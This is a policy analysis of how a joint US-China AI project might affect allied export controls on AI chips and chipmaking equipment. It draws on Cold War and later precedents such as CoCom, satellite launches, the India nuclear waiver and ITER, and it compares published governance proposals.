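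Exceptions weakened the controls on trade with China a good deal before any government announced a change of policy. Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament in January 1957 that the exceptions procedure "gives us some latitude" (Hansard, 1957). CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) reports that exceptions for China rose sharply in the second half of 1956 and reached $79 million for the year. China's recorded imports from the participating countries rose from $110 million in 1955 to $202 million.

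On 7 May 1957 France proposed to phase out the differential within a year. The United States proposed to lift controls on many goods and tighten them on the rest. Neither plan won unanimous support. By 23 May the United States and most other members had accepted a compromise, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it. On 30 May Lloyd announced that Britain would apply the same control lists to China as to the Soviet bloc. He told Parliament that he expected most of the others to follow (Hansard 1957).

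West Germany and Japan had been ready to relax their controls on trade with China for some time, according to Huang (2001), in *American Business and the China Trade Embargo in the 1950s*. In 1958 the control regime's members adopted a single set of rules and cut the number of embargoed items from 181 to 118, as Time's *Cutting the List* reported. The United States kept its complete embargo on China until 1971.

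The US Defense Department wanted limited sanctions against Britain, but President Eisenhower did not punish it. He had asked the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to reconsider, though he saw little value in the differential himself. In 1958 he also agreed to make exceptions for Canadian subsidiaries of American companies after the Canadian government complained. Because it was subject to American law, Ford's Canadian subsidiary had turned down a Chinese inquiry about 1,000 vehicles at a time when Canadian car workers were losing their jobs.

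The differential collapsed partly because it denied China little. China could buy many of the restricted goods through the Soviet bloc or from smugglers, at a higher price. The CIA estimated that if the United States kept its own embargo, ending the differential would save China at most $35 million a year in transport costs and price premiums, compared with $408 million in recorded imports from non-communist countries in 1956. In terms of the earlier condition for keeping a control, the share of supply denied was low, and the lost sales caused resentment in countries that depended on exports.

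In this case Britain relaxed its rules and the United States did not, which is the reverse of what a joint AI project would involve. Britain also wanted ordinary trade, not a supervised project. The case is better evidence of what might happen later, if one ally responded to an American exemption by dropping a control. Once Britain had moved in public, the others could follow with little diplomatic difficulty. But they had wanted to for years, so Britain's decision probably affected the timing more than the outcome. Most of the regime also stayed in place, because the members still embargoed for China the goods they embargoed for the Soviet bloc.

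### American requests in the 1970s

CoCom's exceptions normally covered a single sale. A company asked its own government, which submitted the case to the other members, and the decision had to be unanimous. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. (The office was a research body that served Congress.)

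The United States had the longest control list of any member and a reputation for strictness, yet it obtained 48 percent of the exceptions that CoCom approved between 1971 and 1978. It was also the main obstacle to other members' requests. CoCom rejected only 31 of the 1,087 cases it considered in 1977, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31.

Countries needed exceptions only for restricted goods that they sold, which is a more innocent explanation than hypocrisy for the number of American requests. Computers accounted for most of the exceptions by value, and American companies were the preferred or only suppliers of many of them.

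European officials and businesspeople complained that Washington scolded them for being too commercial while it asked for more exceptions than anyone else. CoCom's rules called for a decision within 18 days, and the United States broke the deadline more than any other member. The Europeans suspected that American officials delayed European requests to give American companies time to win the orders. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this suspicion might be unfounded. American reviewers were slow with their own companies' applications too, and some didn't know that the deadline existed.

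In July 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. A French company eventually won the contract, and in April 1979 Carter reversed his decision. European critics said that Washington had held up the sale until foreign competitors lost interest and then approved it, even though the French company had profited from the delay. Allies can evidently resent an American exception even when their own firms have benefited from American strictness.

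It is harder to tell whether this resentment made allies comply less. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the standard history of CoCom, Michael Mastanduno argues that allied compliance depended heavily on how the United States behaved. In his account, to lead the regime well, Washington had to keep the lists to goods of clear military value, so that allies believed in them, and hold its own companies to the rules it wanted others to enforce. It also had to run the process without seeming to serve American trade or some unrelated quarrel with Moscow. Mastanduno thinks the United States often failed at this, particularly in the 1970s, and that its own exceptions then made it hard to ask others for discipline. CoCom recovered in the 1980s as Washington gave it more attention.

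The embargo list barely changed in length between 1972 and 1976, going from 151 items to 149, which fits the first part of this argument well. The evidence on compliance is thinner, because members kept violations secret. Members had openly overridden CoCom, by claiming a national interest, only about 12 times in 30 years. But governments also left awkward cases off the agenda, and American executives complained of sales that CoCom should have stopped, such as French semiconductor technology that went to Poland.

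American leverage was also weakening over this period. In the early 1950s American aid to Western Europe was worth more than Western Europe's trade with the Soviet bloc, so Washington had a good deal to withhold. The aid then fell and the trade grew. By the 1970s the allies would probably have been harder to lead even if the United States had asked for no exceptions. Mastanduno's argument seems right but incomplete, and we cannot use the CoCom record to separate the effect of American conduct from that of weaker American leverage.

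In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a later article about controls on China, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) argue that control regimes also tend to grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. If they are right, the allies might enforce the list more willingly after Washington took a marginal item off it for everyone. But leaving the list alone and exempting American suppliers to a joint AI project would repeat the conduct that the Europeans complained about in the 1970s.

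### Computers for China

The computer sales to China that CoCom allowed as exceptions are a closer parallel to a joint project than the 1957 break, because some of the exceptions were limited to a particular site and purpose. Gong (2025) reconstructed these sales in *Computers for China*, using archives in several countries.

In 1974 the French subsidiary of Control Data, an American company, agreed to sell China a Cyber 172 computer for finding oil under the seabed. The sale needed an American licence and CoCom's approval. The main problem was making sure China used the machine only to look for oil. Washington wanted inspections, which China refused. The company and the Chinese buyer agreed instead that a technician would stay at the site for 18 months and might visit afterwards, but would not have unrestricted access to the computer. Washington approved the sale in October 1976, after repeated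 French pressure. China received the machine in September 1979.

In 1975, American officials had refused to allow the export of a comparable computer made by Burroughs, another American company. That machine had many possible uses, including metallurgy and hydraulic engineering, so it would have needed stricter safeguards on site. A computer that could do only one job was easier to exempt. AI chips are much more like the Burroughs machine, because the same chip can train a model for medicine or for military planning.

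Another sale caused a dispute over suppliers, as a joint project might. In July 1978 the United States asked CoCom to let IBM sell a computer to a factory in Shenyang. Japan objected that it should make the request itself, because IBM's Japanese subsidiary assembled the machine and the main parts came from outside the United States. West Germany supported Japan. The United States withdrew its application in September, Japan submitted one, and CoCom approved it. The governments disagreed about which of them had authority over the export, not about whether China should get the computer.

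West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment they were worried that CoCom might fall apart if its members treated China better than other communist countries. This is one of the few clear forecasts about an exception that later events tested.

From 1979 the Carter administration favoured China over the Soviet Union in its export licensing, and it told allies to discuss their sensitive sales to China with Washington directly, outside CoCom. The Japanese foreign ministry complained that the United States and Britain were putting diplomacy ahead of the committee's procedures. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington proposed in March 1980 that CoCom should also favour China. The Netherlands and Norway soon agreed. France also agreed, but first asked the United States to stop holding up three French sales to China. Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands insisted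 that no other country should get the same treatment.

CoCom survived, and at about the same time its members adopted a policy of allowing no exceptions for the Soviet Union, according to a National Academies study of American export controls. The members agreed to phase CoCom out only after the Cold War, on 16 November 1993, according to Lipson (1999), and they replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement.

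The German forecast probably failed for two reasons. First, every member with something to sell could profit from the easier treatment of China. In May 1982, for example, after two years of negotiation, the United States and Japan agreed to approve two equally advanced computers for China together, one from IBM and one from Hitachi. Second, the members still had a common adversary in the Soviet Union, and selling to China looked like a way of working against it.

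The second reason would not apply to a joint AI project. In 1980 China was the exception to controls aimed at other countries, but today it is the main target of the chip controls. The allies would have to relax their rules for some Chinese buyers while enforcing them against others under the same government, often in the same city.

### American satellites on Chinese rockets

In 1988 the Reagan administration made another exception for a named purpose when it decided to let American-made satellites travel to China for launch on Chinese rockets. American companies got cheaper launches and China earned foreign currency. The satellites stayed under guard and then went into orbit, so China never owned the technology inside them.

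Technical information still leaked to China under the exception, through help with its rockets. Long March rockets carrying American-made satellites failed in 1992, 1995 and 1996. Hughes had built the first two satellites and Loral the third. Insurers wanted to know what had gone wrong before they would cover more launches, so engineers from the satellite companies investigated and shared technical information with their Chinese counterparts. The US Defense Department later concluded that Loral and Hughes had committed a serious violation in 1996 by providing a defence service without a licence.

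A select committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, a Republican, approved a classified report in December 1998 and published a version of it in May 1999. The committee found that Hughes and Loral had given China information that made its rockets more reliable, and that some of it was also useful for ballistic missiles. It also criticised security at launch sites, where the satellite companies relied on private guards. The report covered much more than satellites. Scholars at Stanford University published a critique in which they accused it of errors and unsupported conclusions.

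It is hard to say how much China gained. A 1998 review by several government departments found that American help might have let China identify the cause of the 1996 failure sooner. But China might have found the cause alone a few months later. Loral and Hughes denied wrongdoing at the time. Loral settled the government's case in 2002 with a $20 million fine, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, settled for $32 million in 2003.

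In the autumn of 1998, before the committee had finished, Congress moved satellite licensing from the Commerce Department back to the State Department, which licenses weapons. The change took effect on 15 March 1999 and applied to satellites and their parts whatever their destination. A European company that bought an American satellite component therefore needed permission under rules written for weapons, although the company had nothing to do with the failures in China.

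At the time, American companies had nearly 70 percent of the world's satellite sales, according to the news site SpaceWar. European manufacturers had good reason to look for other suppliers. The French-Italian company Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it said contained no parts covered by the American weapons rules, and China launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. The effort ended in 2013, after an American supplier, Aeroflex, admitted that it had exported parts for such satellites without the required licences. By then Congress had allowed looser rules for satellites going to most countries, but not to China.

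The Europeans were responding to the strict rules of 1999. There is little sign that the original exception for American companies had bothered them. But the exception led to the leak, which led to the strict rules, so Washington eventually lost some allied cooperation because of it. The toolmakers that now advertise machines without American parts are doing much the same thing as the Europeans did.

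This case resembles a project exemption for AI chips more closely than any other here. The goods were American, the place and purpose were fixed, and guards watched the hardware. But the engineers had a strong reason to help their Chinese partners, because they all wanted the next launch to work. In a joint AI project, American and Chinese engineers would spend months fixing faults together in the same data centre, and a licence for chips would not settle what they could tell each other. Unlike the satellite launches, a joint project would share some knowledge on purpose, and the governments could decide in advance what to share. The satellite companies did not ask their government to do that in 1996.

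### India's waiver and Pakistan's reactors

The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates exports of nuclear goods. Under guidelines it adopted in 1992, members should supply a country without recognised nuclear weapons status only if it accepts international inspection of all its nuclear facilities. India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could not meet that condition.

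On 6 September 2008, after heavy lobbying by the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, which let members supply Indian civilian facilities that were under inspection. India had promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the group's export guidelines. The group decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest but did not block it.

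The United States had pressed for the exception for India, but other suppliers benefited first. France signed a nuclear agreement with India on 30 September 2008, ten days before the United States signed its own. Russia went on to build more reactors in southern India. American companies were slower, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

China had meanwhile been building reactors in Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and doesn't accept inspection of all its facilities. The order of events matters for deciding whether the waiver caused the later sales:

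1. China agreed in 1991 to build a first reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. It agreed to build a second in 2004, shortly before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.
2. In October 2008, a few weeks after the India waiver, Pakistan's foreign minister said that China would help to build two more reactors.
3. China argued that an agreement from before 2004 covered these reactors, Chashma 3 and 4. The United States disagreed, since China had not mentioned them when it joined the group. Construction began in 2011.
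4. China then built two larger reactors near Karachi, which began operating in 2021 and 2022.

The waiver was very probably not why China wanted to sell. China had supplied Pakistan for 17 years by then, and Pakistan was its closest partner in the region. China's legal argument did not depend on the waiver, because it could have made the same claim about its older agreement if the group had refused India.

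The waiver made it harder to object to China's sales. The United States had just persuaded the group to set aside its main rule for a friendly country, and China was now setting it aside for another. American officials could point out that they had asked for permission and China had not. This difference was real but unlikely to sway Beijing. The waiver probably made the sales diplomatically easier for China, and perhaps brought them forward.

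For a joint AI project, the parallel would be an ally that already wants to make a sale and cites an American exemption when Washington complains. The parallel is loose because the waiver was open-ended and covered a whole country's civilian programme, whereas a project exemption would cover one site. Washington can also put pressure on the Netherlands and Japan as allies, which it could never do with China.

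### Russia and the space station

In 1991 a Russian space agency, Glavkosmos, agreed to sell India rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen, along with the technology to make them. The United States objected that the technology could help India build long-range missiles, and in 1992 it imposed sanctions on both Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency. Russia did not belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that limit such exports, and its space industry badly needed the money.

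Washington then made Russia a better offer, and in July 1993 Russia agreed to withhold the production technology and follow the regime's export rules. On 2 September Vice President Al Gore and Russian Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed agreements that opened part of the commercial launch market to Russia and set out plans for a joint space station. The United States was to pay Russia $400 million for work that included American visits to the Russian station Mir. The joint station's other partners (the European countries, Japan and Canada) joined in inviting Russia that December. Russia became a full member of the missile regime in 1995.

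India still received complete engines from Russia, but it had to work out how to make its own, and it did not successfully launch a rocket with an Indian-made engine until January 2014. Some of that delay had other causes, but the control regime still seems to have had a real effect, because Russia gave up a specific sale it had already agreed to make.

Russia's restraint had limits. In the late 1990s American officials believed that Russian organisations were helping Iran's missile programme. Congress passed the Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000, which limited American payments to Russia for the space station unless the president certified that such help had stopped. By 2005 the United States was about to retire its space shuttle and would need Russian Soyuz capsules to carry its astronauts. To keep the project running, Congress had to relax the law that year so that NASA could go on paying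 Russia, even though the United States had used the same project to restrain Russia in 1993.

This is the best evidence that a shared project can lead a difficult partner to show restraint. Its politics resemble those of a joint AI project, since the United States brought a former adversary into a programme that its allies had already joined. But Russia agreed to limit what it sold to others. A Chinese promise not to pass AI technology to third countries might be useful, but it would not directly help the allied controls, which limit what China can buy. China also needs the money far less than Russia did in 1993.

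### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, India and Russia. They signed the agreement in November 2006, and it came into force in October 2007. The governments that matter most to the chip controls, except Taiwan's, therefore already belong to the same large technical project, though the Netherlands takes part through the EU.

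The EU pays about 45 percent of the construction cost and each of the others about 9 percent. Members contribute most of this in kind, by making components at home and shipping them to the site. Japan, for example, supplies large superconducting magnets, South Korea has made parts of the steel vessel that will hold the hot gas, and China supplies power equipment and parts of the magnet system. Each government decides what leaves its own territory, and China could take part without hosting the whole machine.

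Article 20 of the agreement, on non-proliferation, allows members to use material, equipment and technology from the project only for peaceful purposes and bars them from passing these on for use in nuclear weapons. Under the same article, the agreement does not require a member to transfer anything in breach of its own export control laws. A member can therefore refuse to send a component or a design without leaving the project or breaking the agreement.

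No member of ITER appears to have dropped a nuclear export control because of it. This is encouraging, but ITER is a fairly easy case because an experimental fusion reactor has little immediate military value and most of its parts have hardly any commercial market. The Japanese companies that made ITER's magnets did not see American competitors selling the same magnets to forbidden customers in China. ITER has also had long delays, partly because components from different countries have to fit together. In 2024 its managers put off the start of research operations until 2034. AI developers who replace their chips every few years could not work at that pace.

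### When exceptions spread

| Case | Could other members share the business? | What limited the exception | Effect on the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| China differential, 1957 | Yes, by following Britain | The Soviet list, which still applied | The extra rules for China collapsed |
| American requests, 1970s | Yes, with their own requests | One sale at a time | Resentment, and more goods sold |
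| Preference for China, 1980 | Yes | No other country qualified | CoCom held, and China could buy more |
| Satellite launches | Few had satellites to launch | Guards and a fixed purpose | Know-how leaked, then the rules tightened for everyone |
| India waiver, 2008 | Yes, and France and Russia did | Inspected civilian sites | Objections to China's sales became harder |
| Space station, 1993 | The allies were already partners | Russia gave up a named sale | Russia joined the missile regime |
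| ITER | Every member makes parts | National export laws still apply | No visible weakening |

None of these exceptions destroyed a control regime by itself. When members did abandon controls, as in 1957, they had wanted to sell for years and thought the rules achieved little, and an exception gave them the occasion. By that standard, an exception would put Japan's control on etching machines at more risk than the Dutch control on EUV.

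The CoCom cases also show that a regime can survive while its controls weaken. In the 1970s, CoCom approved nearly all the exceptions its members requested. Any member could block a sale, so members that wanted their own requests approved had a reason to approve the others'. This probably helped keep the members together, but it also sent more computers to the countries they were trying to restrict. The same could happen with a joint AI project. If ASML and Tokyo Electron could supply it on the same terms as Lam, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have less to complain about, but China would get more chipmaking machines.

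The space station and ITER avoided this problem in different ways. Washington asked Russia for something specific in 1993, when Russia was short of money and had not yet received the benefits. ITER asked for much less, but it left every member's export laws in place, so no government had to choose between the project and its controls. The satellite launches also had a fixed purpose and guarded hardware, but they still went wrong because nobody had settled what the engineers could say to each other after a rocket failed.

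## Can a joint project be designed so that the allies keep their controls?

A joint project could probably leave the Dutch and Japanese equipment controls intact if it used finished AI chips and required no chipmaking equipment. Getting Beijing to join on those terms would be harder. The published proposals for sharing or limiting advanced AI explain what China would receive, but few explain who would decide about Dutch, Japanese and South Korean exports.

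### What the proposals offer China and the suppliers

The proposal closest to a joint project is *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025). It would merge a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, with funding from both governments. The merged laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The governments would also split inference compute (the computing power that runs finished models) roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib argue that neither country could then gain a decisive military lead from AI.

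Equal shares of computing power might require exempting far more chips from the controls than the few thousand H200s in earlier examples. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. American companies were expected to install more than 14 million AI chips in the United States that year. Goldstein and Salib do not say whether the split covers only the laboratory's computers or all the computers in the two countries' possession. If it covers all of them, Washington would have to give up most of its chip controls. Goldstein and Salib do not mention export controls or the countries that supply chips and equipment.

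Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note its author calls a work in progress, gives supplier countries a much larger role. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China is not a founder because Washington would presumably refuse, but it could join later. The proposal leaves out Taiwan to make Chinese membership more likely.

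Under Forethought's plan, China's access to AI goods would depend on its conduct. If it trained very large models without the project's permission, members would cut off all AI-related trade, which is stricter than today's controls. If it refrained, it could buy access to some of the project's models and would receive a share of the profits. Only members could buy frontier chips, but they could use them outside the project, so membership would give China general relief from chip controls. The plan has no rule on chipmaking equipment.

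Forethought also lists threats that could persuade Washington to share control with its allies. The supplier countries could threaten to withhold EUV machines and other essential equipment from the United States, or to supply China instead. The Dutch and Japanese governments could allow sales to China under their own laws, at least until Washington extended American rules to their firms. South Korea could not do so with HBM, because an American rule already binds its firms. An ally that threatened to supply China would be treating its export control as a bargaining chip, which would be a bad sign for whether the control would last.

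Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that a joint American and Chinese project is "neither feasible nor desirable" because advanced AI has too many military uses and the risk of spying and theft is too high. He prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers. Washington would probably make the decisions after consulting them, and they could withdraw if they disagreed. Belfield ranks this partnership as the least feasible of his three options, behind private projects and a purely American one.

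He would keep the chip controls and eventually turn them into a wider agreement, whose members would sell the best chips only to countries that a new agency certified as meeting international safety rules. China could therefore get chips by meeting those rules, without joining the project. This avoids most of the problems of a project exemption, but only because China stays outside it.

A different approach is to limit AI development by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would ban large training runs and put nearly all AI chips under monitoring. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, and each would have a veto.

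The draft agreement is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Its technical body would approve chip sales between member countries by default and track the chips. The council would have to agree by consensus to sales of equipment for making AI chips, after weighing the risk that the buyer would divert the machines or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips typically last only a few years, whereas a country could join, use the equipment to build a chip industry, and then withdraw.

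The equipment rule would let Washington keep American, Dutch and Japanese machines out of China. But it applies to sales between any two members, so China could also block an ASML delivery to Samsung or Intel. The Dutch government would have no vote on either sale unless it later joined the council. Scher and colleagues expect that countries with particular leverage over AI development might be added, but they do not name the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea as members.

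| Proposal | China's role | Supplier countries' role | Chips for China | Equipment for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib | Equal partner | Not mentioned | Roughly equal inference compute | Not mentioned |
| Forethought | May join later | Founders with a minority of votes | Available to members | No rule |
| Belfield | Outside the project | Partners whom Washington consults | After verified compliance | Restricted in the same way |
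| Scher and colleagues | Council member with a veto | No initial seat on the council | Presumed approval, with tracking | Needs American and Chinese consent |

Plan A is also an agreement to limit AI, not a laboratory. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published it in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

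According to the summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A would begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the others could check what those companies were doing. This would fit national export laws fairly well. But the order of joining is a weakness, because the Dutch and Japanese governments might be asked to support terms that Washington and Beijing had already settled.

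### Leaving equipment out

The simplest way to protect the allied controls is to give the project finished chips and grant no exemptions for equipment. Those chips contain their memory, so the project would not need separate HBM. Chinese factories would gain no new machines, and the Dutch and Japanese controls would deny China about as much as before. Lam and Applied Materials would not win orders that Tokyo Electron had to refuse.

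This protects the security motive and, in part, reciprocity. It would not remove the Dutch complaint that Nvidia profits while ASML forgoes sales. After Washington decided earlier to take a share of Nvidia's and AMD's Chinese revenue, Elly Rostoum asked in *Chip challenge goodbye export controls* why Europeans should give up lithography sales if Washington was selling export licences. A project that bought Nvidia's chips would raise the same question, but it would be easier to answer if Washington took no fee and allied governments had agreed to the sale.

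The exclusion would have to cover spare parts and servicing, because these can keep a lithography machine running for decades. An exception for maintenance would benefit every customer of the factory that received it, though it might look like a small concession to Beijing.

How much this would reduce China's willingness to join depends on what it wants from the project. If Beijing mainly wants access to a leading model, it could accept imported chips. If it wants a chip industry that Washington cannot cut off, the offer would leave out the part it values most. Beijing's rationing of H200s suggests that self-reliance matters a great deal to it.

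China could still bring some processors of its own. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made by repeated DUV exposures in 2022, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), and Chinese researchers are exploring whether the method can also produce 5-nanometre chips. The method is too expensive for most chipmakers elsewhere, but a government that values independence may accept the expense. Those processors would need HBM, so Beijing would probably next ask the allies to ease their controls on memory.

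### Giving the suppliers a vote

Making the supplier countries founding members of the project would address their objection to controls that Washington imposes without their agreement. Their officials would also have access to the project's inspection reports, so a Japanese minister would not have to rely on Washington's assurance that machines or chips had stayed in place.

The voting rules in Forethought's plan would give the allies less protection than their status as founders suggests. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Most decisions need a simple majority, so Washington could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Four founders could therefore block a major decision, so the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need one more, such as Germany.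 A smaller group might also be able to block one by withholding more than a third of the votes, depending on who held the other 33 percent.

Forethought's list of major decisions does not include export relief, but it does include excluding a country that is willing to pay and follow the rules. Such an exclusion would need two-thirds of the votes, so the rules as written seem to prevent the allies from keeping China out against Washington's wishes. Once China was a member, it could buy frontier chips, so Washington could bring about chip relief even if every other founder objected.

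A better rule would require a separate vote on each type of relief and give each supplier government a veto over goods made in its territory. The Netherlands could block the sale of an ASML scanner but could not stop Nvidia from selling a server. This would resemble ITER, whose members keep their own export laws. A veto over all relief would also protect allies from displacement, but it would let one small country stop the project.

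Giving allies votes doesn't guarantee that they will restrict exports. If ASML and Tokyo Electron both hoped to equip a project factory, the Dutch and Japanese governments might trade votes to make the project larger, much as CoCom members approved each other's exceptions. The veto would help allies feel fairly treated, but it would keep machines out of China only as long as at least one government wanted to refuse them.

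Beijing would probably strongly dislike these voting rules. Countries and companies that join Forethought's project later could buy a combined 23 percent of the shares. Even if China bought all of those, it could not block a major decision alone. It would be paying into a body controlled by the United States and eight of its partners, several of which restrict exports to China. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because it lets China block any council decision but initially gives the suppliers no power to do so.

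As a compromise, China could have an equal say over the project's research and safety rules while the suppliers kept control of their exports. Beijing might accept that more easily than a minority vote on everything, though it would still depend on foreign governments for chips.

### One licence for all suppliers

The governments could also agree on a single project licence in place of separate American, Dutch, Japanese and South Korean decisions. No international body could issue it under existing law, so in practice it would be a set of matching national licences. It might work as follows:

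1. The project lists the goods it needs, with quantities, sites and permitted users.
2. Each supplier government checks the list and decides whether to approve its own firms' goods.
3. The governments issue their national licences on the same day, with the same conditions and expiry date.
4. If one government finds a leak, all of them pause deliveries while inspectors investigate.

This mainly protects reciprocity. Lam could not win an order just because the Commerce Department finished its paperwork before METI did, and SK Hynix would know that Micron faced the same conditions. It also protects the security motive if all the governments receive the same evidence about leaks.

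A common process would reveal a refusal before anyone had built a factory or delivered half of its machines, though it would not make the governments agree.

The arrangement would need a new forum because, as Allen and Goldston point out, the Wassenaar Arrangement is too slow and inflexible. If the new group also agreed to keep HBM from other Chinese buyers, South Korea might be able to cite it as the multilateral cooperation that Korean law requires for the country to impose its own control.

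The MATCH Act could penalise an ally for issuing its part of the common licence, so Congress would need to exempt the licence for every participating ally as well as for American firms.

A jointly signed licence would let more governments delay or refuse deliveries to China. It might also make China's supply more stable, because Washington would find it awkward to withdraw a licence that three allies had also signed. Beijing would prefer a licence that no government could cancel alone, while an ally worried about leaks would want to stop deliveries at once. A short automatic pause followed by a joint decision might satisfy both, but an ally would still have to be free to cancel in the end for its national law to have much force.

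### Paying for lost sales

A joint project could compensate allies for the cost of keeping their controls. Forethought suggests that a large increase in demand for chips could leave suppliers no worse off even if they agreed not to sell to countries outside the arrangement. Belfield proposes an advance market commitment, in which the project promises to buy the next generation of chips before companies make them. Either method would help ASML indirectly, because chipmakers with guaranteed orders can afford more scanners.

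Extra orders would be worth little to ASML while it cannot meet demand, but far more in a slump. A guarantee that paid out only in bad years would therefore cost less than a fixed payment and provide the money when ASML needed it more.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Washington promised to pay ASML half the shortfall if its annual sales outside China fell below €35 billion, roughly what the company expects for 2026. If those sales fell to €30 billion, Washington would pay €2.5 billion. The guarantee would have to end if the Dutch government dropped its export control, because otherwise ASML could receive both the money and the Chinese orders. Congress might well refuse to insure a profitable Dutch company.

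General demand for chips would not compensate Tokyo Electron for losing a Chinese customer to Lam, because Lam would also get extra orders elsewhere. A rule that barred both firms from supplying the project, or let both compete for its orders, would protect Japan better. Money cannot easily make up for Chinese retaliation either, as Nexperia's customers found.

Compensation would do little to reduce China's willingness to join if Washington paid for it from its own budget. Beijing would object to funding it from a common budget. It could also offer allied firms large orders in return for export licences, and Washington's payments would have to compete with those offers. A signed contract would be more convincing than a political promise, especially after the American reversals of 2025.

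### Relief in stages

Washington and its allies could release goods gradually, after China had taken steps that inspectors could verify. Belfield would loosen chip controls on this principle, and Scher and colleagues propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures before a full treaty. A joint project might use stages like these:

1. China registers the project's data centre and the other large chip clusters of its Chinese participants. Inspectors check the register, and Washington licenses a first batch of chips.
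2. After a year of unannounced inspections and consistent usage records, Washington licenses a larger batch.
3. If the project needs Chinese processors, the suppliers release HBM in small lots. Each new lot depends on inspectors accounting for the last one.
4. Equipment stays excluded unless every supplier government agrees, after several years of inspections, that relief is safe.

Exempting goods in stages serves the security purpose of the controls better than a single large exemption, because an early leak would involve a small quantity of goods and would delay the rest. The register could also help with displacement, which inspectors at the project's own data centre cannot detect. If it included the participants' older chips, inspectors could see when those chips became available and who used them next.

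The draft treaty goes much further. Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and would update the register at least every 90 days. But its inspectors would look for forbidden training runs, so they might not object if a freed cluster ran permitted models for the Chinese military, one of the uses the export controls are meant to prevent.

Easing the controls in stages works best if the partners can also reverse it. Under Plan A, the computing capacity built since the deal began would be destroyed if the deal collapsed. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the two countries could build their new centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. The American centres might be in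 Mongolia, for example, and the Chinese ones in Canada. The same summary says that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new one.

A secure kill switch may not be ready in time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a capable state secretly trying to cheat. They think engineers could then add the controls to existing chips within one or two years. A project that started in 2027 would therefore have to depend on inspectors at first.

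Beijing would be giving up a lot, because it would have to reveal where its chips were before it received much in return. It would also have to trust Washington to deliver the later stages, and Washington's treatment of the Korean chip plants has given Beijing little reason to. Small stages would reduce the risk to both sides. Beijing could also ask for matching steps from Washington, such as inspections of the project's American data centres, so that it was not the only government under scrutiny.

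Plan A's critics doubt that any sequence would satisfy both Washington and Beijing. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan attracts China with access to algorithms and time to catch up, but that Washington would probably reject those concessions. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as "technologically enforced containment". This objection is strong against a project that withheld equipment and released chips slowly, but weaker against one that gave Chinese participants full access to the finished model, because they would gain something valuable even if China's chip industry did not.

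### Should the controls outlast an agreement?

Supporters of cooperation can argue that ending some allied export controls would be a benefit of a working joint project, because the controls are a means of reducing danger from AI and the project might reduce it more. If both governments had the same models and could inspect each other's large data centres, the allies would have less reason to deny China chips. They could recover lost sales, and China would have less reason to retaliate against them.

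Goldstein and Salib do not discuss export controls, but their case for equal access to AI points in this direction. The draft treaty applies similar reasoning to chips. Members may generally buy them because inspectors monitor their use. The treaty is more cautious about chipmaking equipment, which could help a country that later left the agreement.

The argument is persuasive for chips that inspectors can monitor. It is weaker for goods that could support the Chinese military in ways unrelated to the project. A Dutch control on scanners, for example, limits chips for weapons and surveillance as well as for training large models, and sharing one AI model would not settle the concerns about weapons and surveillance. The allies would also need several years of evidence to tell whether the project worked. If they relaxed controls before then, Chinese factories might receive machines that nobody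 could recover.

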